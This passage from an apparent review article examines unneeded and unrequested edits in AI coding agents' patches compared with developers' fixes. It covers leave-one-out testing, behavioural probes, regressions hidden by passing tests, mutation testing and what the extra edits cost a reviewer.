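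In whole repositories, Goel and colleagues found that agents' source code was about as necessary as developers' code. That result is compatible with these because the standard of comparison differs. For an injected bug, the model's patch is compared with a fix of one or two tokens, while for a repository task it is compared with the patch of a developer who may also have changed more than the fix required. The output format may matter too, since a model that has to print the whole function can reword any line with no extra work, whereas an agent that edits a file in place has to select each passage it replaces.

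## Which edits in an agent's patch the fix needs

Researchers don't know the smallest fix for a bug in a real repository, so they can't subtract it from the patch to find the excess, as they could for injected bugs. Goel and colleagues instead remove pieces of the patch and rerun the task tests. If the tests still pass without a piece, the fix did not need it, at least by the standard of those tests. Goel and colleagues grade the gold patches the same way.

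### The leave-one-out test

The procedure starts from a resolved patch and splits it into units, the blocks of changed lines that can be reverted on their own. A new or deleted file is a single unit, however long it is. A program then goes through the units one at a time:

1. It restores the unit's lines to what they were before the patch and leaves all other units in place.
2. It runs the task tests.
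3. If a test fails, the unit is needed. If every test passes, the unit is unneeded.
4. It puts the unit back and moves on to the next.

Necessity precision is the share of units that turn out to be needed:

```text
necessity precision = needed units / all units in the patch
```

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bug. A function called `parse_date` raises an error when it receives an empty string, and the issue asks for `None` instead. The only test checks that one call. The developers' fix adds two lines, while an agent's patch has four units:

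| Unit | Test result without it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the input has the right type | Passes | Unneeded |
| Return `None` for an empty string | Fails | Needed |
| New name for a local variable | Passes | Unneeded |
| Debugging message in the log | Passes | Unneeded |

One of the four units is needed, so the necessity precision is 0.25. A score of 1 means that removing any single unit makes a test fail.

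Whether an edit counts as needed depends on the tests as much as on the patch. If the test also passed a number to `parse_date` and expected a clear error, the type check would be needed. Goel and colleagues therefore treat the share of unneeded units as an upper bound on the true excess. Their main score, code necessity, is necessity precision calculated on code units only.

### Edits that depend on each other

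Removing one unit at a time gives the wrong answer when two units do the same job. Suppose an agent guards against the empty string both in `parse_date` and in the function that calls it:

```python
def read_field(text):
    if text == "":        # guard A
        return None
    return parse_date(text)

def parse_date(text):
    if text == "":        # guard B
        return None
    ...
```

A test that calls `read_field("")` passes if only one of guards A and B is removed, because the other catches the empty string. It fails if both are removed. Under the leave-one-out test, both guards count as unneeded and the patch scores 0, although the fix needs one of them.

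Such pairs seem to be rare. Goel and colleagues simultaneously removed 2,717 agent units that remained unneeded under a stricter check, described below. Of 6,724 patches, 6,710 still passed that check. Redundant guards would be among the removed units, since removing either one alone changes nothing, so they can have affected at most the 14 patches that failed.

Dependencies can also make unneeded code appear necessary. If an agent adds a pointless check and a helper function that the check calls, the tests pass without the check but crash without the helper. The leave-one-out test then counts the helper as needed, although both could be removed together, so the share of unneeded units is not a strict upper bound.

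In *TRIM*, Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026) avoid both errors by making each successful removal permanent before trying the next. Their program tries to remove everything the agent wrote between two test runs, then whole files, then single edits, and keeps a removal only if the tests still pass. It would delete one of the two guards and keep the other, and it would delete the pointless check and then the helper. They applied it to patches that SWE-agent wrote with Claude Sonnet 4 for SWE-bench Verified. In 327 patches that still solved their tasks afterwards, the program removed 20.0% of the changed lines in files that existed before the patch, and 17.8% of the hunks.

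In one sympy task, the agent's patch had five hunks in three files, and the program cut it to a single line identical to the developers' fix. However, the program found nothing to remove in 237 of the 327 patches.

The program had only the tests that the agent had written and run, so if the agent had tested an unnecessary feature, the program would keep it. The 20% figure is good evidence that agents leave removable code behind, but Mathai and colleagues did not run the program on developers' patches, so the figure cannot show whether agents leave more than people do.

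### How much of a developer's fix is needed

Developers' bug-fixing commits also contain changes that aren't part of the fix. For *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues had four people label each changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. In the median commit, 75% of the changed lines in production code were part of the fix. *Extracting Concise Bug-Fixing Patches from Human-Written Patches in Version Control Systems* (2021) describes unrelated changes as common in such commits.

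With comments and whitespace left out, the labels from Herbold and colleagues imply that about 70% of the production lines served the fix, 10% served something else, and the labellers could not agree on the remaining 20%. Even careful readers are often unsure whether a line is part of a fix, so we should not expect any grading method to find a sharp boundary.

### Agents and developers under the task tests

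Goel and colleagues graded resolved patches from 18 models in Copilot CLI, together with the human patches for the same tasks.

| Benchmark | Agent patches | Human patches | Code necessity, agents | Code necessity, developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 6,728 | 470 | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| DeepSWE | 932 | 103 | 0.797 | 0.785 |

By this measure, agents' code is about as necessary as developers' code. On SWE-bench Verified, agents lead by 2.3 percentage points, but part of this lead comes from which tasks they solved. When each model is compared with the developers only on the tasks it resolved, the lead averages about 1.7 points across the 18 models. On DeepSWE, the same kind of comparison turns the agents' apparent lead into a 0.5-point deficit, which is too small to matter.

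An average score of 0.887 means that 11% of the code units in an agent patch are unneeded on average. Pooling the units of all patches gives a much higher share:

| Author | Unneeded share, average over patches | Unneeded share, all units pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 11% | 26% (3,987 of about 15,190) |
| Developers | 14% | 33% (434 of 1,317) |

The two shares differ because a patch with a single code unit always scores 1, since removing that unit brings the bug back and makes a test fail. Suppose three patches have one unit each and a fourth has seven units, three of them unneeded. The unneeded shares are 0%, 0%, 0% and 43%, which average 11%. Across all four patches, three of the ten units are unneeded, or 30%.

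Single-unit patches make up 56% of the agents' patches but contain only a quarter of their code units, so they lower the average unneeded share per patch far more than the pooled share. Half of the developers' patches have a single unit. Among patches with at least two units, an average of about 25% of the code units in an agent's patch are unneeded, compared with 27% in a developer's. The pooled shares for these patches are higher, at roughly 35% and 40%, so patches with more units tend to have a larger unneeded share.

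The 11% is the average share of unneeded code per patch. The 26% is the share of all agent-written blocks in the collection that are unneeded, so it better describes what a team accumulates over many patches.

Neither figure captures unnecessary edits inside a needed unit. An agent that rewrites a whole function in one unbroken block still scores 1, even if changing one line would have been enough. Zhu and colleagues did measure this kind of over-editing, on short functions with injected bugs, which may partly explain why agents look better here. The ranking of the models hardly changed when Goel and colleagues also weighted units by their number of lines, but weighting can't detect these unnecessary edits either.

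### What the extra edits are

Extra edits are the unneeded units of a patch together with its test edits. Their make-up differs sharply between the two benchmarks:

| Type of extra edit | SWE-bench Verified | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 61% | 26% |
| Code | 21% | 58% |
| Documentation | 13% | 12% |

Comments and formatting account for another 5% on SWE-bench Verified.

The leave-one-out test can't measure whether the tests an agent adds are worthwhile, because SWE-bench grading ignores them. Counting them as ordinary units would lower the average necessity precision on SWE-bench Verified from 0.887 to 0.472, and the score would mostly reflect how few tests a model writes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 would score 0.848 and GPT-6.1 Sol 0.273, although they score 0.929 and 0.887 on code alone.

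In the Java commits that Herbold and colleagues studied, 39.6% of all changed lines were tests and 14.0% were documentation. Tests made up a larger share, 60%, of the lines in the agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that agents write more test code per fix than people do, but the comparison is rough because the Java commits come from other projects and date from 2001 to 2019.

Code dominates on DeepSWE, probably because its tasks ask for new features. About 80% of the code units in an average DeepSWE patch are needed, so the 58% is not the share of code that is unnecessary.

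### The stricter check

The task tests cover only some behaviour, so a unit can serve the fix even if no test fails without it. To find such units, Goel and colleagues added behavioural probes, which are short scripts that call the changed code and print what it returns. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote probes for each code unit whose removal had not made any test fail. The model was given the issue and shown how removing the unit changed the code, but it did not see the task tests or the gold patch. Each script then ran on the project with the full agent patch, with that patch minus the unit, and with the gold patch.

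Under the stricter check, a unit is needed in either of two cases:

- A task test fails without it.
- Removing it changes the scripts' output, and the gold patch behaves like the full agent patch.

Suppose the developers' fix for `parse_date` also returns `None` for a string of spaces, a case no test covers. A unit in the agent's patch that does the same is needed under the stricter check but not under the tests. The agent's type check is still unneeded if the developers added nothing like it.

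The stricter check changed the verdict for 1,263 of the 3,559 agent units (35%) and 363 of the 432 developer units (84%). Goel and colleagues also report a more lenient rule, which counts a unit as needed if it causes any change in behaviour, whether or not that change matches the gold patch.

| A code unit is needed if removing it | Agents | Developers | Agents' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails a task test | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
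| Fails a task test or changes any observed behaviour | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |
| Fails a task test or changes behaviour that the gold patch shares | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 points |

Under the stricter check, the agents' small lead over the developers becomes a larger deficit. Under the task tests, 11 of the 18 models score significantly above the developers and three score significantly below them. Under the stricter check, no model scores significantly above the developers and 12 score significantly below them. The deficit widens to 11.0 points when the comparison includes only patches with at least two code units.

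The result does not seem to come from a flaw in the probes. The scripts detected a change for all 112 agent units that the tests had already shown to be needed. Some unneeded units could not be probed, mostly because the gold patch had no code to compare or a script ran too long. When every patch with such a unit is left out, there is still a deficit of 3.8 points. Claude Opus 5.5 classified 308 of the units as a second opinion, and its classification matched the first model's for 287 of them.

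A more serious problem is that the stricter check holds the two sides to different standards. It compares the developers' patch with itself, so every developer unit that changes behaviour matches. If the developers had written the type check, it would count as needed in their patch even if the issue did not ask for it, but in an agent's patch it counts as unneeded unless the developers wrote one too.

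This difference accounts for the whole reversal. Moving from the lenient rule to the stricter one leaves the developers at 0.970 and lowers the agents from 0.978 to 0.925, a drop of 5.3 points. A deficit was likely from the start because only the agents could lose points at this step. Its size is more informative, since it estimates how much untested behaviour agents change in ways the developers did not.

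Some of that behaviour may be reasonable. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, read 77 patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the gold patch. In 46.8% of them, the agent implemented something similar slightly differently, and in 27.3% it changed more behaviour than the developers did. They also found that many issues in SWE-bench Verified are too vague to settle every detail. When an issue leaves a case open, a difference from the gold patch is not necessarily a mistake.

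The check may also undercount the unneeded code in developers' patches. It classes about 71 of their 1,317 code units as unneeded, or 5%. Goel and colleagues report 3% and compare it with the 33% under the task tests, but the 3% appears to be an average over patches, while the 33% is pooled. Both 3% and 5% are well below the 10% of production lines that the labellers in the Java study assigned to something other than the fix. The languages and units differ, but developers do include unrelated changes in their fixes, and a check that uses their own patch as the standard cannot detect the unrelated changes that alter behaviour.

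There is still good reason to give the gold patch special weight, because maintainers read and merged the developers' extra changes, while nobody has accepted the agents'. Of the agent units that the probes examined, 45% changed behaviour that the gold patch leaves as it was, and a maintainer would have to decide whether each change is welcome. The lenient rule does not account for this, because it would count a unit as needed even if the unit only broke something.

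A fairer test would compare the developers' patch with a fix for the same bug by another developer working independently. The gap between the two patches would show how much of the 5.3 points is ordinary disagreement between developers. Goel and colleagues had no second set of human fixes, so their data support parity under the task tests but don't settle whether agents make more unrequested changes than developers do.

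### Differences between models

The models differ from one another more than the average agent differs from the developers. The table shows selected results under the task tests. The gap is the difference between each model and the developers on the tasks that the model resolved.

| Model | Tasks resolved, Verified | Code necessity, Verified | Gap to developers | Code necessity, DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
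| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.946 | +5.9 points | 0.798 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 76.4% | 0.929 | +5.5 points | 0.821 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.900 | +4.2 points | 0.790 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 0.889 | +2.5 points | 0.749 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.0% | 0.873 | −0.3 points | (one task solved) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 73.2% | 0.791 | −7.6 points | 0.801 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 0.789 | −7.4 points | 0.730 |
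| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 0.765 | −9.5 points | 0.748 |

Only the three Gemini Flash models score significantly below the developers on SWE-bench Verified, and they also wrote the most source code relative to the gold patches. They remain below the developers in a statistical model that accounts for each task separately, and on the 99 fully graded tasks that all 18 models resolved, so the particular tasks they solved do not explain their low scores.

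Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 resolve almost the same share of tasks, 81.4% and 80.6%, but Gemini leaves 1.23 unneeded code units per task, compared with 0.34 for Sonnet.

Agents that write similar amounts of source code can differ in code necessity. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol have size ratios of 0.86 and 0.84 relative to the developers' source code, but their code necessity is 0.922 and 0.887, respectively.

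The harness seems to matter little for code necessity. On tasks that both harnesses resolved, three models averaged 0.926 in Claude Code and 0.923 in Copilot CLI on SWE-bench Verified. Six GPT models on DeepSWE scored 0.787 in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 0.794 in Copilot CLI. These comparisons cover few models and no Gemini models.

### Whether better models write less unneeded code

On SWE-bench Verified, code necessity is almost unrelated to how many tasks a model resolves. The rank correlation (−1 for opposite rankings, +1 for identical ones) is −0.10, and the uncertainty range includes zero. On DeepSWE, the correlation is −0.59 across 17 models, so models that solve more tasks tend to leave more unneeded code.

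Differences in which tasks the models solve explain little of the correlation. Stronger models might solve harder tasks, which would take longer patches with more unneeded code. But when Goel and colleagues compared each model with the average of all models on the same task, the correlation weakened only to −0.52. The three Gemini models don't explain it either. The published scores for the other 14 models still give a correlation of about −0.54.

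A possible reason is that a feature request leaves many cases to anticipate, and a model that handles more of them will pass more of DeepSWE's hidden tests. It will also include code for some cases that no test checks, which the leave-one-out test counts as unneeded. Some of the unneeded code on DeepSWE may therefore be a by-product of thoroughness. No experiment has tested this explanation, and 17 models from four providers are a small sample for any correlation.

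### The check on SWE-bench Pro

Goel and colleagues repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Pro for the two models with complete runs.

| Model | Tasks compared | Code necessity, model | Code necessity, developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 345 | 0.609 | 0.499 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 272 | 0.597 | 0.481 |

Both models score more than 11 points higher than the developers, a far wider margin than the average model's on SWE-bench Verified. This lead is less impressive because passing the task's tests requires only about half of the developers' code. Either the developers did a lot of work beyond the task description, or the tests check only part of what the task required. If the tests are incomplete, an agent could score higher by leaving out required work that the developers did.

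The developers' code necessity scores also vary by benchmark, at roughly 0.86 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.79 on DeepSWE and 0.49 on SWE-bench Pro, so a model's score means little without the developers' score on the same tasks. The check covers only two models, so it can't extend the ranking.

### The missing human judgements

No person has yet confirmed that a reviewer would want to remove the code units that testing identified as unneeded. Goel and colleagues prepared 80 units for people to label as required, over-editing or unsure, but so far have only preliminary labels from two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The two models gave the same label to 72 of the 80 units. Both models also wrote some of the patches in the study.

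As a substitute, the researchers checked whether unneeded units tend to lie outside the functions that the developers changed. About 43% of the units that were unneeded according to the tests did, compared with about 9% of the rest, judging by their figures. A unit's size predicted its position no better than chance. This supports the measure over simple line counts, but the check again treats the developers' patch as the standard. More than half of the unneeded units are inside functions that the developers also changed, where a reviewer might well see them as part of the fix.

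Code that reviewers delete would be more direct evidence. In *What to Cut?*, Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) report that a notable portion of AI-generated code is deleted during pull request review, and they trained a model to predict which functions reviewers will remove. Given one function that reviewers deleted and one that they kept, the model rates the deleted one as more likely to be removed 87% of the time. A deletion can have many causes, including a change of plan, but it records a person's decision that the project could do without the code. Running the leave-one-out test on the same pull requests would show how often its results match the reviewers' decisions.

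## Whether the extra edits hide regressions

About a quarter of the code units in agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified can be removed without any task test failing. Tests that still pass when code is missing may also pass when that code breaks something. But code that the tests don't check isn't necessarily faulty. It may only make the patch behave differently from the gold patch, it may make an unrequested change to the program's behaviour, or it may cause a regression, meaning that something that worked before the patch no longer does.

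The invented `parse_date` bug from the previous section shows the difference. Suppose again that the developers' fix returns `None` for both an empty string and a string of spaces, and that the function has always accepted date objects as well as strings.

| What the agent's patch does | Differs from the gold patch | Unrequested change | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still raises an error for a string of spaces | Yes | No | No |
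| Gives a clearer error message for numbers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rejects date objects | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Automatic tools can find differences in behaviour, but someone still has to decide which ones are faults. *DiffTestGen* (2026) describes a tool that writes tests to expose how a code change affects a program's behaviour. The tool found differences in 78.2% of the pull requests it examined, as expected given that most pull requests are meant to change behaviour.

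### How a passing patch can break something

SWE-bench grading runs only the test files that the developers changed, so an agent that fixes the bug elsewhere or also edits a neighbouring module can break code whose tests never run.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all the test files in each project on 877 patches that had passed the task tests on SWE-bench Verified. The patches were written by three systems that were among the best in early 2025. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the gold patch passes, not counting tests of coding style and tests that gave inconsistent results over 20 runs.

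One of the 68 patches was for a Django task about storing session data in an older format. The agent's new encoding function passed the task tests, but Django's existing decoding function couldn't read the encoded data. The test that reveals this is in a file the developers had not changed.

Even a test that runs can go uncounted. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that SWE-bench's program for reading test logs misread the names of tests whose output spans several lines. In one Django task, it failed to read 55 tests on the PASS_TO_PASS list. After repairing the program, they found 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified that the original had wrongly recorded as passing.

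Leaderboards don't show how often agents break working code. As *TDAD* (2026) points out, SWE-bench runs the PASS_TO_PASS tests, but its rankings don't report the results separately. A patch that fixes the bug and breaks something else therefore gets the same score as one that fixes nothing.

In *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a framework for numerical computing, 16.1% of Claude 4.7's patches and 27.1% of Claude 4.6's broke at least one existing test. Codex 5.4 solved more tasks than Codex 5.3 but broke existing tests in more of its patches (36.7% compared with 28.1%). These figures aren't comparable with the 7.8% above, because they include patches that failed their task.

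### Tests that tell two patches apart

Running every existing test helps only where the project has tests. Wang and colleagues therefore built PatchDiff, a program that uses a language model to write new tests on which the agent patch and the gold patch disagree:

1. It looks for functions that the developers' tests call directly and that lead to code changed by either patch. It keeps at most ten, starting with those closest to the changed code.
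2. For each function, it gives GPT-4o mini both patches, the surrounding code and examples of how existing tests reach the changed code. The model has to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
3. It runs each new test 20 times with each patch. The test counts if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. Running all the developers' tests would not have caught 83% of the patches PatchDiff flagged.

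One of them was for a sympy task. When a user turned off simplification in sympy, creating an ordinary point raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted." CodeStory, one of the three systems, skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever simplification was off. Ordinary points then worked, but sympy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it had correctly rejected before. The developers repaired the check instead. CodeStory's patch changes only a few lines, all part of the fix, so a patch can cause a regression without any extra edits.

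Wang and colleagues then read 77 of the 260 flagged patches to judge whether they were wrong:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: the fix breaks other behaviour | 11 |
| Wrong: the fix is incomplete | 6 |
| Wrong: an unrelated edit changes behaviour | 3 |
| Wrong: clear coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Uncertain | 51 |

The researchers judged 22 of the sampled patches (28.6%) certainly wrong. If that share holds for all the flagged patches, about 11% of the passing patches are wrong. This figure includes patches that only the full set of developer tests exposed. The true share could be higher, because the researchers could not decide on two thirds of the sample. In one uncertain case, from the plotting library matplotlib, the agent's patch and the gold patch both let users save a figure and load it again. After loading, one property of the figure is empty with the agent's patch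 but available with the gold patch, and the issue doesn't specify which is right.

The three patches with unrelated edits are the clearest examples of extra edits hiding a fault. One of them, for a Django task, fixed the bug but also repeated a nearby line, which put duplicate entries in a list. Much more often, the fault was in the fix itself, so deleting every unnecessary edit would not have corrected most of the wrong patches.

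Extra behaviour may be riskier than the rest. In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from behaviour that only the agent had changed, such as handling for an additional kind of input. Eight of those 21 patches (38%) were certainly wrong, compared with 14 of the other 56 (25%). With so few patches, the gap could easily be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues also had a model, GPT-4o, write extra tests and choose where they belonged. A program then flagged any agent patch that gave different results from the gold patch. Two of the researchers reviewed the disagreements and concluded that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had inadequate tests, and that 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks (15.7%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, the figures were 23 tasks and 170 of 599 patches (28.4%). Both percentages cover only the tasks with inadequate tests,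 so they overstate the error rate for the benchmarks as a whole.

Wrong patches of this kind don't necessarily contain regressions. In a task from the charting library seaborn, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test removed values from both coordinates at once. An agent's patch raised an error when the new test removed values from only one. The patch needed more code to be correct.

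### What the untested code does

The studies by Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues judge whole patches. Goel and colleagues examined the extra code more directly, with the short scripts they used for their stricter check. They ran the scripts on 3,559 of the agents' code units that the task tests do not need. Removing the unit changed the program's behaviour in 88.5% of cases, for example by causing an error on an unusual input or suppressing one. The table sorts the units by which version the gold patch resembled:

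| How the gold patch behaves where removing the unit makes a difference | Units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As if the unit were absent | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| Like the agent's full patch | 1,263 | 35.5% |
| Like neither version | 169 | 4.7% |
| Like one version in some cases and the other in others | 133 | 3.7% |
| No difference found | 408 | 11.5% |

The 35.5% is code for behaviour that the developers also introduced but did not test. Deleting it because the tests still pass could make the fix incomplete. The 11.5% is mostly redundant code, such as a repeated check. That code takes time to read but is otherwise safe for a reviewer to ignore.

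The units in the 44.6% group are the most likely to hide regressions. Goel and colleagues call them unrequested changes, though the comparison shows only that the developers did not make them. There is fewer than one such unit for every four patches, so fewer than a quarter of the patches contain any. The group would include both units that turn a crash into a clear error message and units that reject valid input. Wang and colleagues read their 77 patches to make this kind of distinction, but nobody has done so for the 1,586 units.

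Developers also make untested changes in behaviour. In the stricter check, 84% of their unneeded units changed behaviour. The exact shares depend somewhat on which model writes the scripts. When two models examined the same 388 agent units, GPT-6.1 Sol found a change in 89% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 81%.

### How well the tests guard the extra code

Working code can break when someone later edits it. Researchers use mutation testing to estimate how well tests would catch such breakage. A program inserts one small artificial bug at a time, for example by deleting a statement or changing a constant, and reruns the tests. The tests catch the bug if a test that used to pass now fails.

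Goel and colleagues inserted 1,962 such bugs into code that agents had written for 271 tasks, all in patches that also edited tests. Of the bugs, 1,725 were in code that the task tests need, and the other 237 were in code the tests don't need.

| Tests | Bugs caught in needed code | Bugs caught in unneeded code | All bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files the agent edited | not reported | not reported | 45.6% |
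| Tests the agent added or changed | 73.2% | 31.2% | 68.1% |
| Task tests | 83.4% | 31.2% | 77.1% |

The task tests were bound to do badly at catching bugs in unneeded code, because code counts as unneeded if the tests still pass without it. They still catch some of the bugs, since a broken line can do more damage than a missing one. For example, deleting the type check in `parse_date` doesn't affect ordinary strings, but reversing its condition makes the function reject every string.

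The result for the agents' own tests is more revealing because the definition doesn't force it to be low. Agents could have tested their additional checks and special cases as thoroughly as the fix, but their tests catch less than a third of the bugs in that code. Both sets of tests are therefore poor at catching bugs in the extra code.

The agents' tests still add protection. They catch considerably more of the bugs than the existing tests in the same files, and they catch 102 (22.7%) of the bugs that the task tests miss. Most of this added protection covers the fix itself. Based on the published counts, the agents' tests catch about 28% of the missed bugs in needed code but only about 13% of those in unneeded code. Roughly 60% of the bugs in unneeded code get past both the task tests and the agents' tests.

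These rates may overstate how well the tests catch real mistakes, because artificial bugs are often cruder. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes test writing, found tests that miss an even cruder bug. In one task, the benchmark replaces the body of an email-processing function with `return 0`. GPT-5.4's test used only messages the function had already seen, for which the correct result is also 0, so the test still passed.

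*SWE Atlas* examined failures by the best models and found that the agents often covered many cases but checked them weakly. They also rarely tested what should stay unchanged, which is how tests would catch a regression. These examples come from failures, so they don't contradict the 68.1%, but they are a reason not to treat the number of test lines as a measure of protection against regressions.

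Good tests matter more when an agent returns to the same project. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of requests, each building on the code left by the last. For every model, regressions were the most common cause of a chain's first failure, at 37% to 55%. In 1,251 of the regressions, a test of earlier behaviour failed. In 1,111 of those cases, the agent had never seen the test, which covered a feature it had built for an earlier request. Tests that an agent leaves in its patch remain available for the next task, although *BOBA* does not measure how many of these failures they would have prevented.

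### Fixes after agentic pull requests are merged

Some faults pass both tests and review and are found only after the merge. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) counted how often merged pull requests from the AIDev dataset needed a repair. They looked for bug-fix pull requests merged within 30 days that edited at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether each one repaired the earlier change, and a human check agreed with 90% of the repairs it identified.

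Over the same period in 2025, 3.68% of agentic pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agentic pull requests as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes that appeared within 30 days came in the first week.

A follow-up fix does not always mean there was a regression, since the first pull request may have solved only part of the problem. Differences in how people record corrections may also contribute to the gap. The agent that wrote the original pull request also opened 69.6% of the fixes to agentic pull requests, and someone working with an agent may open a separate pull request for a small correction that a developer working alone would include in their next change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues applied the same search to both groups, but it misses corrections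 that are part of a larger change.

Agents do better in other data. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that developers do not modify agents' code sooner than human code in the same projects. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that when each pull request counts once, agents' lines are modified at a rate about 17% lower than human lines. But there was no difference in the first 14 days, when many of the follow-up fixes arrive. When developers did modify code, the commit was a bug fix slightly more often for agents' code (35.6%) than for human code (32.5%).

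These results can all be true, because a fix may add a missing case without altering the original lines. Survival is also weak evidence of quality, as *Will It Survive?* acknowledges, since code can stay unmodified because nobody has found its defects yet. This applies especially to extra code, because a check for an input that almost never occurs could be wrong for years without anyone noticing.

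Pull request data also leave out much of agents' work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports that counting pull requests misses 79% of the Claude Code adopters found in commit records. In the follow-up study, only 63 Claude Code pull requests had a full 30 days of data, too few to draw conclusions about that agent.

### Whether larger patches are wrong more often

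None of the work discussed here directly tests whether larger agent patches are wrong more often than smaller ones for the same task. Goel and colleagues cite older research showing that larger changes to human-written software predict more defects. The same is plausible for agents, but a correlation alone would not establish that extra edits cause errors, because difficult tasks need longer patches and are also easier to get wrong.

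The data on follow-up fixes come close to directly testing whether extra edits hide regressions. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues controlled for the number of files in their statistical models but don't report its effect. They found that, among agentic pull requests in the same project, one with ten times as many commits has 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. The number of commits reflects how many rounds of work a change took as well as its size. The odds were only 1.3 times as high for a pull request with ten times as many lines rewritten after it was opened.

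Merge rates are less direct evidence. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), earlier research found that larger agentic pull requests are merged less often. Maintainers do find broken code in agents' patches, but they can also reject a large patch because it is hard to read or does more than they wanted.

Yu and colleagues collected patches that would allow a better test. For each of the 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks with weak tests, they have about 22 passing patches and know which are wrong. Comparing the sizes of the right and wrong patches within each task would remove the effect of task difficulty. The comparison would need to count source code and tests separately, because a long patch with a short fix and many tests may be safer than a short patch with no tests.

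## What the extra edits cost a reviewer

A reviewer has to read an extra line to tell that it is extra, then decide whether it belongs in the patch and check what else it affects. In the invented `parse_date` patch, the renamed variable takes a few seconds to read. The unrequested type check is hardly longer, but to judge it, a reviewer has to find out what the rest of the project passes to `parse_date`. Most of the unneeded code in agents' patches changes behaviour in some way, so this kind of investigation adds more to a reviewer's work than the line count suggests.

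Reviewers can often comment on names, readability and documentation from the diff alone, but they have to understand the whole change and how the program behaves to find functional faults (*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, 2026). The paper also cites research in which unrelated edits made reviewers more likely to miss important changes elsewhere in the same pull request.

Some of a reviewer's work involves code outside the diff. *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, from October 2026, examined 92,042 comments that reviewers left on lines of agentic pull requests in 2,034 GitHub projects. In 6.5% of them, the reviewer named an existing file, function or other item that the pull request had not changed. For example, an agent had edited documentation in the Phoenix project, and the reviewer pointed to a more commonly used version of the documented function. The program used to find these references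 misses many, so the true share is probably higher.

The odds of such a comment were 35% higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in a project. Human pull requests in 1,845 of the same projects showed a similar pattern, so the need to look beyond the diff doesn't seem specific to agents. The comments don't show how long reviewers spent finding the code they named.

### Review time and defects in human-written changes

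Most of the evidence on change size and review predates coding agents. In *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues analysed about 9 million changes reviewed at Google between January 2014 and July 2016. The median change modified 24 lines. Developers waited a median of less than an hour for the first feedback on small changes and about five hours on very large ones. The average number of comments rose with size to a peak of 12.5, for changes of about 1,250 lines. It fell for larger changes because many of the largest contain generated code or large deletions.

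These figures measure waiting and discussion, not working time. A large change may wait for hours because no reviewer has a long enough gap between other tasks.

Team habits can also matter more than patch size. *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices* (Rigby and Bird, 2013) compared reviews at Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and two Google-led projects, Chrome OS and Android. The median change in Chrome OS had 78 lines and took 15.7 hours from submission to the end of the review. In Android, the median change had only 44 lines but took 20.8 hours. Sadowski and colleagues reported a median of under four hours for the whole review process at Google itself.

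Studies of code inspection, in which people read code closely to find faults, come closer to measuring the reading. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) describes an organisation where peer reviewers covered a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68% of the defects. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) uses 200 lines an hour as its acceptable review rate.

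Reviewers who read faster miss more errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), which borrows its advice from research on code inspection, reports one set of measurements at three reading speeds. The last column below is the product of the first two.

| Lines read per hour | Errors found, as a share of lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7% | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5% | 6.8 |
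| 750 | 0.8% | 6.0 |

Inspectors found roughly the same number of errors per hour however fast they read the code. If that holds for patches, a reviewer who spends a fixed ten minutes on each one will find about as many errors in a long patch as in a short one. If the extra edits contain more errors, the reviewer will therefore miss more of them. However, the measurements are old, and the code that inspectors read quickly may have contained fewer errors.

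Few sources give numerical advice on the size of a change. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large, and a developer who could not review more than 50 changed lines well. A typical bug fix in SWE-bench Verified is below all of these limits, even after an agent has added tests.

### METR's maintainer study

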